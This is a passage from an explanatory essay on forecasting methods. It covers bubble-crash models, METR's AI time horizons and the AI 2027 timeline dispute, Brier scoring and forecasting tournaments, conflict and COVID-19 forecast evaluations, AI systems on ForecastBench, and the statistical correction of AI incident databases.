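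The first round covered four assets. For each, the group gave a window with a 60 per cent chance of containing the end of the bubble.

| Asset | 60% window | What happened | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 Oct – 29 Nov 2009 | Rise turned into a plateau, with an 11% fall in the new year | Success |
| European company bonds | 27 Oct 2009 – 16 Jan 2010 | Growth slowed from 20% to 9% a year before the forecast was made | Bubble had already ended |
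| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 – 25 Feb 2010 | 13% fall over 68 days | Success |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 – 16 Mar 2010 | 12% fall, then a strong recovery | Unclear |

The procedure was far stricter than those in the other market studies, but it did not define success. A crash, a modest fall and a slowdown could all count as the end of a bubble, and the group decided which had occurred after seeing the prices. The windows were also wide, with gold's 90 per cent window lasting almost 11 months.

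Sornette and colleagues also did not calculate how often a random window would have done as well. Cotton fell 12 per cent, but it had had similar falls in the previous year. The group searched thousands of price series every week and chose those with the strongest log-periodic pattern. In a search that large, some series will fit well by chance. Two successes out of four could reflect either a useful method or luck.

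The second round of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) again listed gold and cotton as bubbles, this time priced in Swiss francs. Nine days before the date of the new list, the group had declared gold's earlier bubble over. A third round, published under the same title in 2010, listed 27 assets, a more useful number for a test.

### Outside tests of the crash model

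*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (Brée and Joseph, 2010) examined 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Johansen and Sornette had said that the model's fitted parameters should fall within certain ranges before a crash. The parameters did so in only seven of the 11 cases, even though the ranges came from past crashes. Brée and Joseph concluded that the proposed mechanism did not explain the formula, but they also found that a fit could have predicted the large fall of 2008.

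The economist James Feigenbaum tested the oscillations separately. If they are real, they should appear in the daily changes of the price as well as in the price itself. His paper *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* reports that they were not statistically significant in the daily changes of the US S&P 500 index from 1980 to 1986, most of the run-up to the October 1987 crash. The test left out the final year, when the model predicts the largest swings in daily changes, so it is stronger evidence against using the oscillations as an early warning than against the pattern as a whole.

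Recent work has not settled the question. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) reports good fits for two bubbles on the Tehran stock exchange, in 2020 and 2023, but the fits were made after the events. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) is a stricter test, though on simulated computer networks instead of markets. The formula gave early and accurate warnings when the data contained a genuine log-periodic pattern, but it detected none of 12 collapses in the raw data when the collapses arose from the simulation itself. The study warns that a close fit can inspire false confidence, and recommends checking first that the data contain several distinct oscillations.

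### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

Forecasters of AI progress also need a quantity to plot. The most widely used is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

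Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of the tasks that take people 10 minutes and 20 per cent of those that take four hours. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates against the logarithm of human time, so the 50 per cent point, called the time horizon, lies midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, at about 49 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can keep running, and the model may finish a 49-minute task much faster than a person would.

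The horizon was about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and just under an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Over those six years it doubled about every seven months. Using a larger set of tasks, METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every four months or slightly more since 2023. The following month it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent range from 6 to 98 hours. The range was wide because few of METR's tasks were long enough to be difficult for the model.

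A shorter doubling time could mean that progress accelerates continuously, as in the population formula, or that it switched once from a slower exponential to a faster one, for example when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. These two possibilities have very different consequences for AI. Yakovenko's plot of population is similarly ambiguous, because one accelerating curve and two separate regimes both fit reasonably well.

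### Three curves through the same data

Suppose a model's horizon has grown from about a minute to one hour over the past three years, which is six doublings. At least three kinds of curve fit that history. The first is exponential, with a doubling every six months. In the second, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The third is a logistic curve that levels off at 16 hours.

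| | Levelling off | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years ago | 0.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| 18 months ago | 7.7 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Today | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| In 1 year | 3.4 hours | 4 hours | 9.9 hours |
| In 2 years | 8.4 hours | 16 hours | 340 hours |
| In 3 years | 13 hours | 64 hours | 1.25 million hours |

The curves never differ by more than a factor of about 1.4 over past dates, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical measurement of one model. Within two years, the highest forecast is 40 times the lowest, and within three years it is almost 100,000 times the lowest.

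The third curve reaches infinity after 3.4 years because each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes D months, all future doublings together take D + 0.9D + 0.81D + …, which adds up to 10D. Here D is 4.1 months, so the total is 41 months. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time instead, a curve through the same two end points would reach infinity after 8.3 years. Past data could hardly distinguish 5 per cent from 10, so the end date depends mostly on the rate the forecaster assumes.

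### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate its own development within a few years. One of the models behind its dates extrapolated METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a "superhuman coder". This model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and also allowed for ordinary exponential growth.

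In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous critic titotal objected that this model's accelerating curve predicts a superhuman coder within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is today, because all the remaining doublings together take at most ten times as long as the next one. Titotal also argued that the curve, extended backwards, matched METR's historical data poorly, and that the published justification for it was thin.

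Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, which moved its dates later. But he defended the accelerating curve, arguing that going from one-day to two-day tasks may require several new skills, while someone who can manage a one-month project probably already has most of the skills for a two-month project. He also argued that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon by METR's definition has no upper limit.

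Under the second argument, this forecast differs from the population forecast. The number of people cannot be infinite, but an infinite time horizon only means that the success rate never drops below half, however long the task. An end date for this curve is therefore not impossible in itself. But the argument does not show when the horizon becomes infinite, or that each doubling before then takes less time than the last. Progress could stay exponential for many years and speed up only near the end.

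In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one whose forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old one's. The main reason was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Von Foerster's coalitions have a fairly direct counterpart in AI. Better models help researchers write code, run experiments and analyse results, which leads to better models sooner. This feedback is more direct than the one between population and growth, because companies can immediately run many copies of an improved model to help build the next one.

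Feedback alone is not enough to produce a finite end date, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If better AI speeds up research by more than enough to make up for this, each doubling takes less time than the one before, as when δ is above zero. If the two effects balance, growth is exponential. If difficulty increases faster, progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the work.

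Computing power is the most obvious limit. Suppose AI makes coding and analysis ten times faster, but half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, a speed-up of 1.8. Even instant coding and analysis would only double the project's speed. New factories and power stations take years to build, mostly for reasons unrelated to software. But better AI could choose more informative experiments, get the same results from smaller ones and use each chip more efficiently, which could bring the share of time spent waiting below half.

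Training data might also run short, because the supply of human-written text is limited. Companies have partly replaced this text with tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. That works less well for skills that are hard to score, so results on METR's software tasks might overstate progress elsewhere.

People can also react to the forecast, as they could to the one from 1960. A government that believes an accelerating curve may restrict the training of new models or the use of AI in research, which would make the predicted date too early. Investors who believe it may pay for more chips, which would help the forecast come true.

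The failure of von Foerster's curve was visible in the population's growth rate decades before it was visible in the total, and doubling times could provide a similar early sign for AI. In the example above, the accelerating curve completes its next three doublings in 11 months, reaching eight hours, while the exponential curve reaches only 3.6 hours over the same period. A measurement with a range of 6 to 98 hours could not reliably detect that gap, so forecasters would first need many more tasks that take people days or weeks.

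## Weather forecasting methods applied to politics, war and AI

Weather forecasters usually give probabilities, unlike von Foerster's population curve, which gave a single date. For example, they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain and later check whether it rained on about 70 per cent of the days with that forecast. Researchers now do the same for elections, wars, epidemics and AI, but without the physics and measurements that make weather forecasts accurate.

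### What meteorologists have

The equations for how air moves, warms and carries moisture come from established physics and hold in every country and decade. Lewis Fry Richardson, who later studied the sizes of wars, used them during the First World War to calculate a six-hour forecast by hand. His forecast gave a pressure rise of 145 millibars at a place where the pressure had barely changed. Small errors in the starting data caused this huge error, though the equations were sound. Computers and better treatment of the data later made his method work.

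Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations now supply weather forecasters with millions of measurements a day. Since 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has also run a machine-learning model that learned from decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations, so enough good data can partly replace the equations. Weather forecasters also find out quickly whether they were right. They can check a daily rain forecast 365 times a year, whereas US presidential election forecasts can be checked only once every four years.

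Weather forecasters state probabilities, combine several forecasts and score them against what happened. Anyone can do the same for politics and war, even though there are no equations for a coup and no way to measure what a general intends to do next month.

### Two kinds of ensemble

Small errors in a weather model grow. If an error of 0.1 °C doubles every two days, it reaches 0.8 °C after six days and 3.2 °C after ten. Meteorologists therefore run the model many times:

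1. Estimate the current state of the atmosphere from the measurements.
2. Make about 50 slightly different versions of it, all compatible with the measurements and their margins of error.
3. Run the model forward from each version.
4. Count the outcomes. If it rains in London on Saturday in 35 of 50 runs, the chance of rain is 70 per cent, before any correction for the model's past errors.

The spread of the runs also indicates how predictable the weather is. In some weeks all 50 runs agree about Saturday, and in others they diverge by Thursday.

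In politics and epidemiology, an ensemble usually means an average of different models or people's opinions. Its spread measures how much these differ, which may have little to do with how uncertain the future is. For example, if fifty analysts all rely on the same misleading poll, their forecasts will be close together but wrong.

Averaging still helps, but how much depends on how correlated the forecasters' errors are. If 50 forecasters make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is about one seventh of an individual's. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, averaging reduces the typical error by only 29 per cent, and adding thousands more forecasters would barely reduce it further.

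### Keeping score

In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score that most forecasting tournaments now use. For events that either happen or don't, it is

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast ten events. Three of the first five happen, and none of the other five do.

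| Forecaster | First five events | Other five events | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% each | 30% each | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% each | 0% each | 0.12 |
| Ben, if overconfident | 100% each | 0% each | 0.20 |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities match how often the events happened. Three of Anna's ten events happened, as did three of the five that Ben gave a 60 per cent chance. Ben's forecasts are more useful because they separate likely events from unlikely ones, a quality called sharpness. But he would have lost almost all of his advantage if he had rounded 60 per cent up to certainty.

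The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70 per cent and a worse score, 0.30, for saying 100 per cent.

A score means little without a baseline. Anna only needed to know that about three in ten such events happen, which is the base rate. *Revenge of the Experts*, from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, compares using a base rate to a doctor asking how often similar patients have a heart attack or other feared event before reacting to how pale one patient looks. With rare events, even an excellent score can be worthless. If one country in 100 has a coup in a given year, someone who always says "no coup" scores 0.01.

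### The Good Judgment tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament on questions such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and combined their probability estimates. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second.

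The project called the top 2 per cent of its volunteers superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues found that this group stayed accurate over several years, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a survey that now uses superforecasters. Among thousands of participants, some would have reached the top by luck, but they would then have fallen back. The group's continued accuracy is therefore good evidence that some people are better than others at forecasting politics.

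This evidence, however, comes from questions that mostly closed within a year. In Tetlock's earlier research, political experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

### Forecasting deaths in war

The VIEWS project, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, organised a stricter test of statistical models. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 entries from 13 teams. The entries forecast monthly deaths in conflicts involving a government, either for each country in the world or for squares about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle East. Teams submitted forecasts in June 2024 for the 12 months from July, using data up to April.

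Forecasters had to give a range of possible death tolls with probabilities. A forecast that averages ten deaths could mean that about ten people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths and otherwise none, and an aid agency would prepare differently for each. The main score extends the Brier score to such forecasts. For every possible number of deaths, it takes the forecast probability of at most that many deaths, subtracts 1 if the actual toll was within that number or 0 if it was higher, and squares the result. It then adds up the squares.

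Simple forecasts are hard to beat at this task because 87 per cent of monthly country totals and 99 per cent of monthly totals for the squares are zero. In an earlier VIEWS competition, most models did worse than a forecast of no change. For the new competition, the organisers added benchmarks, including one they called "conflictology", which treats a place's death tolls from the past 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes for each coming month. Meteorologists have long used past frequencies as a baseline in the same way.

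*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes an entry from Germany's Center for Crisis Early Warning. One part of the model estimates the chance of any deaths in a square, and another estimates how many there would be. The table shows the model's average error in six test years, next to the error of the best simple benchmark for each year.

| Year | Model | Best simple benchmark | Improvement |
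|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 4% |

The model had the best score every year, but only by a very small margin in 2021 and 2022, when a few squares with enormous death tolls dominated the scores. It was better at predicting where people would die than when. In one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, it put the chance of deaths at less than 1 per cent, but many people died.

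These tests used years that had already passed. In the real forecasts, the conflictology benchmark was leading for both countries and squares in February 2025, according to PRIO, the Oslo institute that helps run the project. The German entry eventually finished first among the contributions for squares, but conflictology was not counted as a contribution, so the ranking does not show that the German model beat it.

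Forecasts that assume last month will repeat itself can be very wrong. A benchmark that projected each map square's deaths in October 2022 through all of 2023 had an error of 9.75, about 44 times that of a forecast of zero deaths everywhere. The main reason was probably the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which was extremely deadly that October and ended with a truce in November.

### COVID-19 forecasts at the turning points

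Epidemiologists had a much better theory to work with, because a virus does spread from person to person. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. The hub collected forecasts every week and combined them into an ensemble. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

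*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. The baseline model's central forecast repeated the latest week's number. Only seven of 22 teams beat it for states and territories, and 11 did for the country as a whole. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble beat the baseline at both levels and was more reliable than most of its members.

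The COVID-19 case forecasts were poorly calibrated. Each team gave a range that should have contained the eventual number of cases 95 per cent of the time, but for some teams it did so only 23 per cent of the time. As the winter wave began in November 2020, even the ensemble's range for the following week contained the true figure in fewer than half of the states and territories. The same happened in later surges, and the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, cases in most places fell outside the range at every forecast horizon.

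The errors were largest when cases were rising or falling fast. In January 2021, for example, the ensemble missed a steep decline. A forecast that extends the current trend quickly goes wrong at such times. If a state has 1,000 cases a week and that number grows by 30 per cent each week, it will reach about 2,860 after four weeks. If people start to avoid each other and the number shrinks by 10 per cent each week instead, it will fall to about 660.

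Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. This probably explains some of the misses, but not all. The Omicron variant drove the December 2021 surge, and a model of behaviour alone would not have predicted it. Lopez and colleagues note that earlier evaluations found the ensemble's forecasts of deaths consistently accurate. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow cases by several weeks, so forecasters already have much of the information they need.

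### When voters read the forecast

People may have avoided each other because they saw cases rising, because they had read a forecast, or because of new rules, and case counts cannot show which of these reasons mattered. In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of a forecast because they decide who sees it. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) did this with election forecasts, which news sites increasingly present as a candidate's chance of winning.

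Westwood and colleagues first showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some read that a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote, and others that she had an 87 per cent chance of winning. The two statements are equivalent under the margin of error the researchers assumed. But people who saw the vote share expected her to get 56.5 per cent of the vote, while those who saw the probability expected 64.6 per cent. Nearly one in ten of those who saw only a probability seemed to mistake it for a vote share.

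In the second experiment, 1,171 people played a voting game for money. Voting cost $1 and raised their team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 otherwise. Before deciding, players saw a forecast with randomly chosen numbers. When a team's chance of winning was 20 points away from even, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95 per cent range 1.8 to 5.1), and at 40 points it fell by 6.9.

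Westwood and colleagues found no detectable effect of the predicted vote share on voting. The estimated effects per percentage point were similar, at 0.17 for the probability of winning and 0.13 for the vote share, but vote shares in the game varied only between 40 and 60 per cent, which made their effect hard to measure. The format still matters because the same forecast is a much larger number when given as a probability. By these estimates, a forecast of 55 per cent of the vote would reduce voting by 0.7 points, and the equivalent 87 per cent chance of winning would reduce it by about 6.

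A game with a $1 fee leaves out civic duty, campaigns and the other contests on the ballot, so the effect in a real election may be much smaller. But other evidence suggests that people vote less when the result seems settled. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. In 2016, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 per cent chance of winning the presidency, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 per cent and Wisconsin by 0.8 per cent. Westwood and colleagues write in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper* that they cannot say whether the forecasts decided that election.

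Forecasts can also affect markets. On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly gave Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House because its model handled partial counts wrongly. The odds on a betting site then moved the same way, and US government bond yields jumped for a short time.

### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

A published forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecaster who knows how people will react can often publish a number that proves correct after they do.

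Suppose a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that each predicted point above 50 costs her 0.2 points because some supporters stay at home. If the published forecast is x, her result is

55 − 0.2(x − 50)

A forecast of 55 produces a result of 54, so it is wrong, but a forecast of 54.2 produces 54.2 and is correct. A forecast that matches the result it produces always exists if the result has no sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

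Governments often change policy abruptly in response to a forecast. Suppose an epidemic will cause 15,000 cases without a lockdown and 4,000 with one, and the government imposes a lockdown whenever the forecast exceeds 10,000. Any forecast above 10,000 then leads to 4,000 cases, and any other forecast leads to 15,000. No single forecast can be correct, so the forecaster has to publish one figure for each policy.

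Even when people react smoothly to a forecast, forecasters need to know how large the reaction is, and the voting game gives only a rough estimate. Nobody had measured the reaction in predictive policing, where patrols also change what gets recorded.

### AI systems as forecasters

Language models now take part in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench, which collects probabilities of future events from people and AI systems. Some questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a computer generates the others from data such as share prices and conflict records. Many tests on past events are unreliable because the answers may be in a model's training data. ForecastBench avoids this problem because the answers to its questions do not exist yet.

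In one of the institute's earlier reports, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 32 and 28 percentage points. A later report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extended the trend and predicted that the models would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

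AI models had likely caught up with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, and 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the computer-generated questions in preliminary results.

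The comparison is weakened by timing, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a single past round of superforecasters' predictions. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells such predictions and so has a commercial interest in the result.

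AI systems did less well on the forecasting site Metaculus. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026 they were close in accuracy to the combined forecast of ordinary users but still well behind the professional forecasters.

ForecastBench also has a strong simple baseline, because it gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price by August and that none had reliably beaten it. A program that copied the price would have done about as well on these questions as the two forecasters that came closest to reliably beating it, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median.

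### From many short questions to one long one

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings, and that a similar series from Metaculus includes questions about podcast rankings. Such questions are useful for measuring forecasting skill because there are many of them and the answers come quickly. But the question of when AI will be able to do most people's jobs is a single question, and the answer may take decades.

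Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10 per cent chance and another gives it 30 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. If they disagree in the same way about 100 unrelated events and ten of them happen, the evidence favours the first by more than 100,000 to 1.

A good record on short-term questions doesn't show that a forecaster will do well on long-term ones. A forecaster can do well over a few weeks by finding the base rate and assuming that little will change, but the outcome over 20 years depends on changes that have no base rate.

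The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in particular risks. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had closed by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent. The groups' overall short-term accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer either estimate.

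### The June 2026 survey of AI timelines

The institute also surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public about the future of AI. In June 2026 it published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

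The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 per cent chance of 2065 or earlier. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that it does gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50 per cent some years after 2050. These are also forecasts of what a panel will believe, which could differ from what AI can do.

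One of the survey's short-term forecasts can already be partly checked. Experts predicted METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate instead of the usual 50. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, within three weeks of the survey opening and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was most of the growth the experts had expected by December.

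This suggests that the experts underestimated the pace of progress on software tasks. It is much weaker evidence that 2050 is too late a date for AGI, because the definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation and sets a limit on cost. Even if the experts were wrong about software in 2026, they could still be right about when AI will be able to do other work, such as law or management.

Long-range forecasts also change quickly. Survey respondents predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale named after Richter's earthquake scale, though its levels are based on judgment, not measurement. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization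 of changing AGI timelines*. New evidence can justify such changes, but nobody can yet check whether they made the forecasts more accurate.

### How AI forecasts can affect AI

A published forecast can become a plan, as happened with computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers built joint timetables around the prediction, and each company invested to keep up because it expected the others to do the same.

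AI laboratories also act on forecasts. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published curves that predicted how much a language model's errors would fall with more computing power and data, which gave companies a reason to pay for larger models. A laboratory that expects AGI soon because of a forecast may also hurry because it thinks its rivals will, or start safety work sooner.

Governments can also react to forecasts. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, so such forecasts do reach senior officials, but this does not show that they change policy.

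To use Simon's method, forecasters would need to know how strong these reactions are, but nobody has measured them or even established whether they bring AGI closer on balance. Forecasters could instead publish one date for a world with strict limits on training and another for a world without them, though they could only score the date for the world that came about.

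## AI incident reports treated as disease surveillance

The COVID-19 forecasts relied on case counts that missed many infected people because they took no test. Results also arrived late, and more testing turned up more cases. Health agencies therefore correct such counts before drawing conclusions from them. Several research groups now try to correct counts of AI incidents in the same way, since most incidents become public only because a journalist writes about them.

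Treating AI incident reports as disease surveillance requires weaker assumptions than applying aftershock or epidemic models, because one incident need not cause another. Researchers still need to know roughly how the reports differ from what happened.

### Delay, exposure and attention

AI incident databases undercount recent months because incidents take time to be added. Epidemiologists estimate missing cases from past reporting delays, a method called nowcasting. If 40 per cent of a month's incidents are usually in the database by the end of that month, 20 records by then suggest a final total of about 50.

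Epidemiologists also divide case counts by exposure, for example by reporting cases per 100,000 people. Suppose reports of harm from a chatbot double from 100 to 200 in a year, while its use triples from 10 million conversations to 30 million. The rate has fallen by a third, from 10 reports per million conversations to 6.7.

The third correction is for attention, because people report more of what is in the news. The three factors in a count multiply:

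reports = use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose that in the chatbot example the share of harms reported fell from 10 per cent to 5 per cent as newspapers lost interest. The 100 reports would then represent 1,000 harms and the 200 reports 4,000, so harms per million conversations would have risen from 100 to 133. A change in the share reported can therefore reverse the result of comparing two years, though a constant share, however low, cancels out.

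The share of AI harms that gets reported has probably changed. Trout and colleagues expect public interest in AI to increase reporting, and familiarity to reduce it as individual failures stop being news. They suspect that growing underreporting is the much larger effect.

### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news articles and other reports about harm or near harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors group the reports into incidents. The editors added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July 2026, when the numbering reached 1,618 (Atherton, 2026). In May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the head of the organisation that runs the database.

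MIT's incident tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by cause, type of risk and severity. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents, and the share involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. MIT warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable and that these trends are only indicative.

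The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that finds news stories automatically. It listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. The OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more media attention.

The editors of the AI Incident Database warn against reading much into short-term changes. Atherton explains that some of the 148 new entries came from working through older reporting, which can produce pronounced clusters, such as the reports from Kosovo in this batch. A burst of new entries may therefore reflect what the editors were working on rather than an increase in harm.

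Deciding what counts as one incident is also hard. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database treats the scandal as one incident, but it could have been one per family, and nobody knows exactly when it began. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that gradual harms may never appear in incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries.

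Automated collection has the opposite problem of counting some events several times. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

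### Six phases of an AI harm

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to build a full surveillance system on the AI Incident Database. During the pandemic, governments used broad phases such as acceleration and decline when exact figures were unreliable. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI harm:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has reported a case.
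2. Rare occurrence: cases appear sporadically.
3. Rapid expansion: incidents grow faster than use.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue at a lower rate and do less damage.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls work and incidents are infrequent.

Abraham and colleagues' pipeline first corrects the incident counts for delay, exposure and media attention, as far as the data allow. It then applies statistical methods to find any lasting shifts in the corrected series. Finally, it uses rules to assign each month to a phase, based on how far that month's count is from the series' average and whether the trend is rising. They also considered Hawkes processes, but the data were too sparse to fit them reliably.

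The rules use no information about mitigation, so a month close to the average with no upward trend counts as "endemic and mitigated" even if nobody has done anything about the harm. For self-driving cars, a small change in one cut-off switches 26 of the 128 months between "mitigated" and "unmitigated".

In the SIR model, an epidemic declines because it runs out of susceptible people. No comparable mechanism moves an AI harm through these phases in order, so the phases describe the incident record but don't explain it.

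### The test on self-driving cars

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days, and to report its total autonomous miles every year. Because the collision reports do not depend on press coverage, Abraham and colleagues could check the AI Incident Database against a nearly complete official record, which is rarely possible for AI.

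The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated (0.123), so one explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Allowing for a two-month delay in media reports raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match, was

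(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

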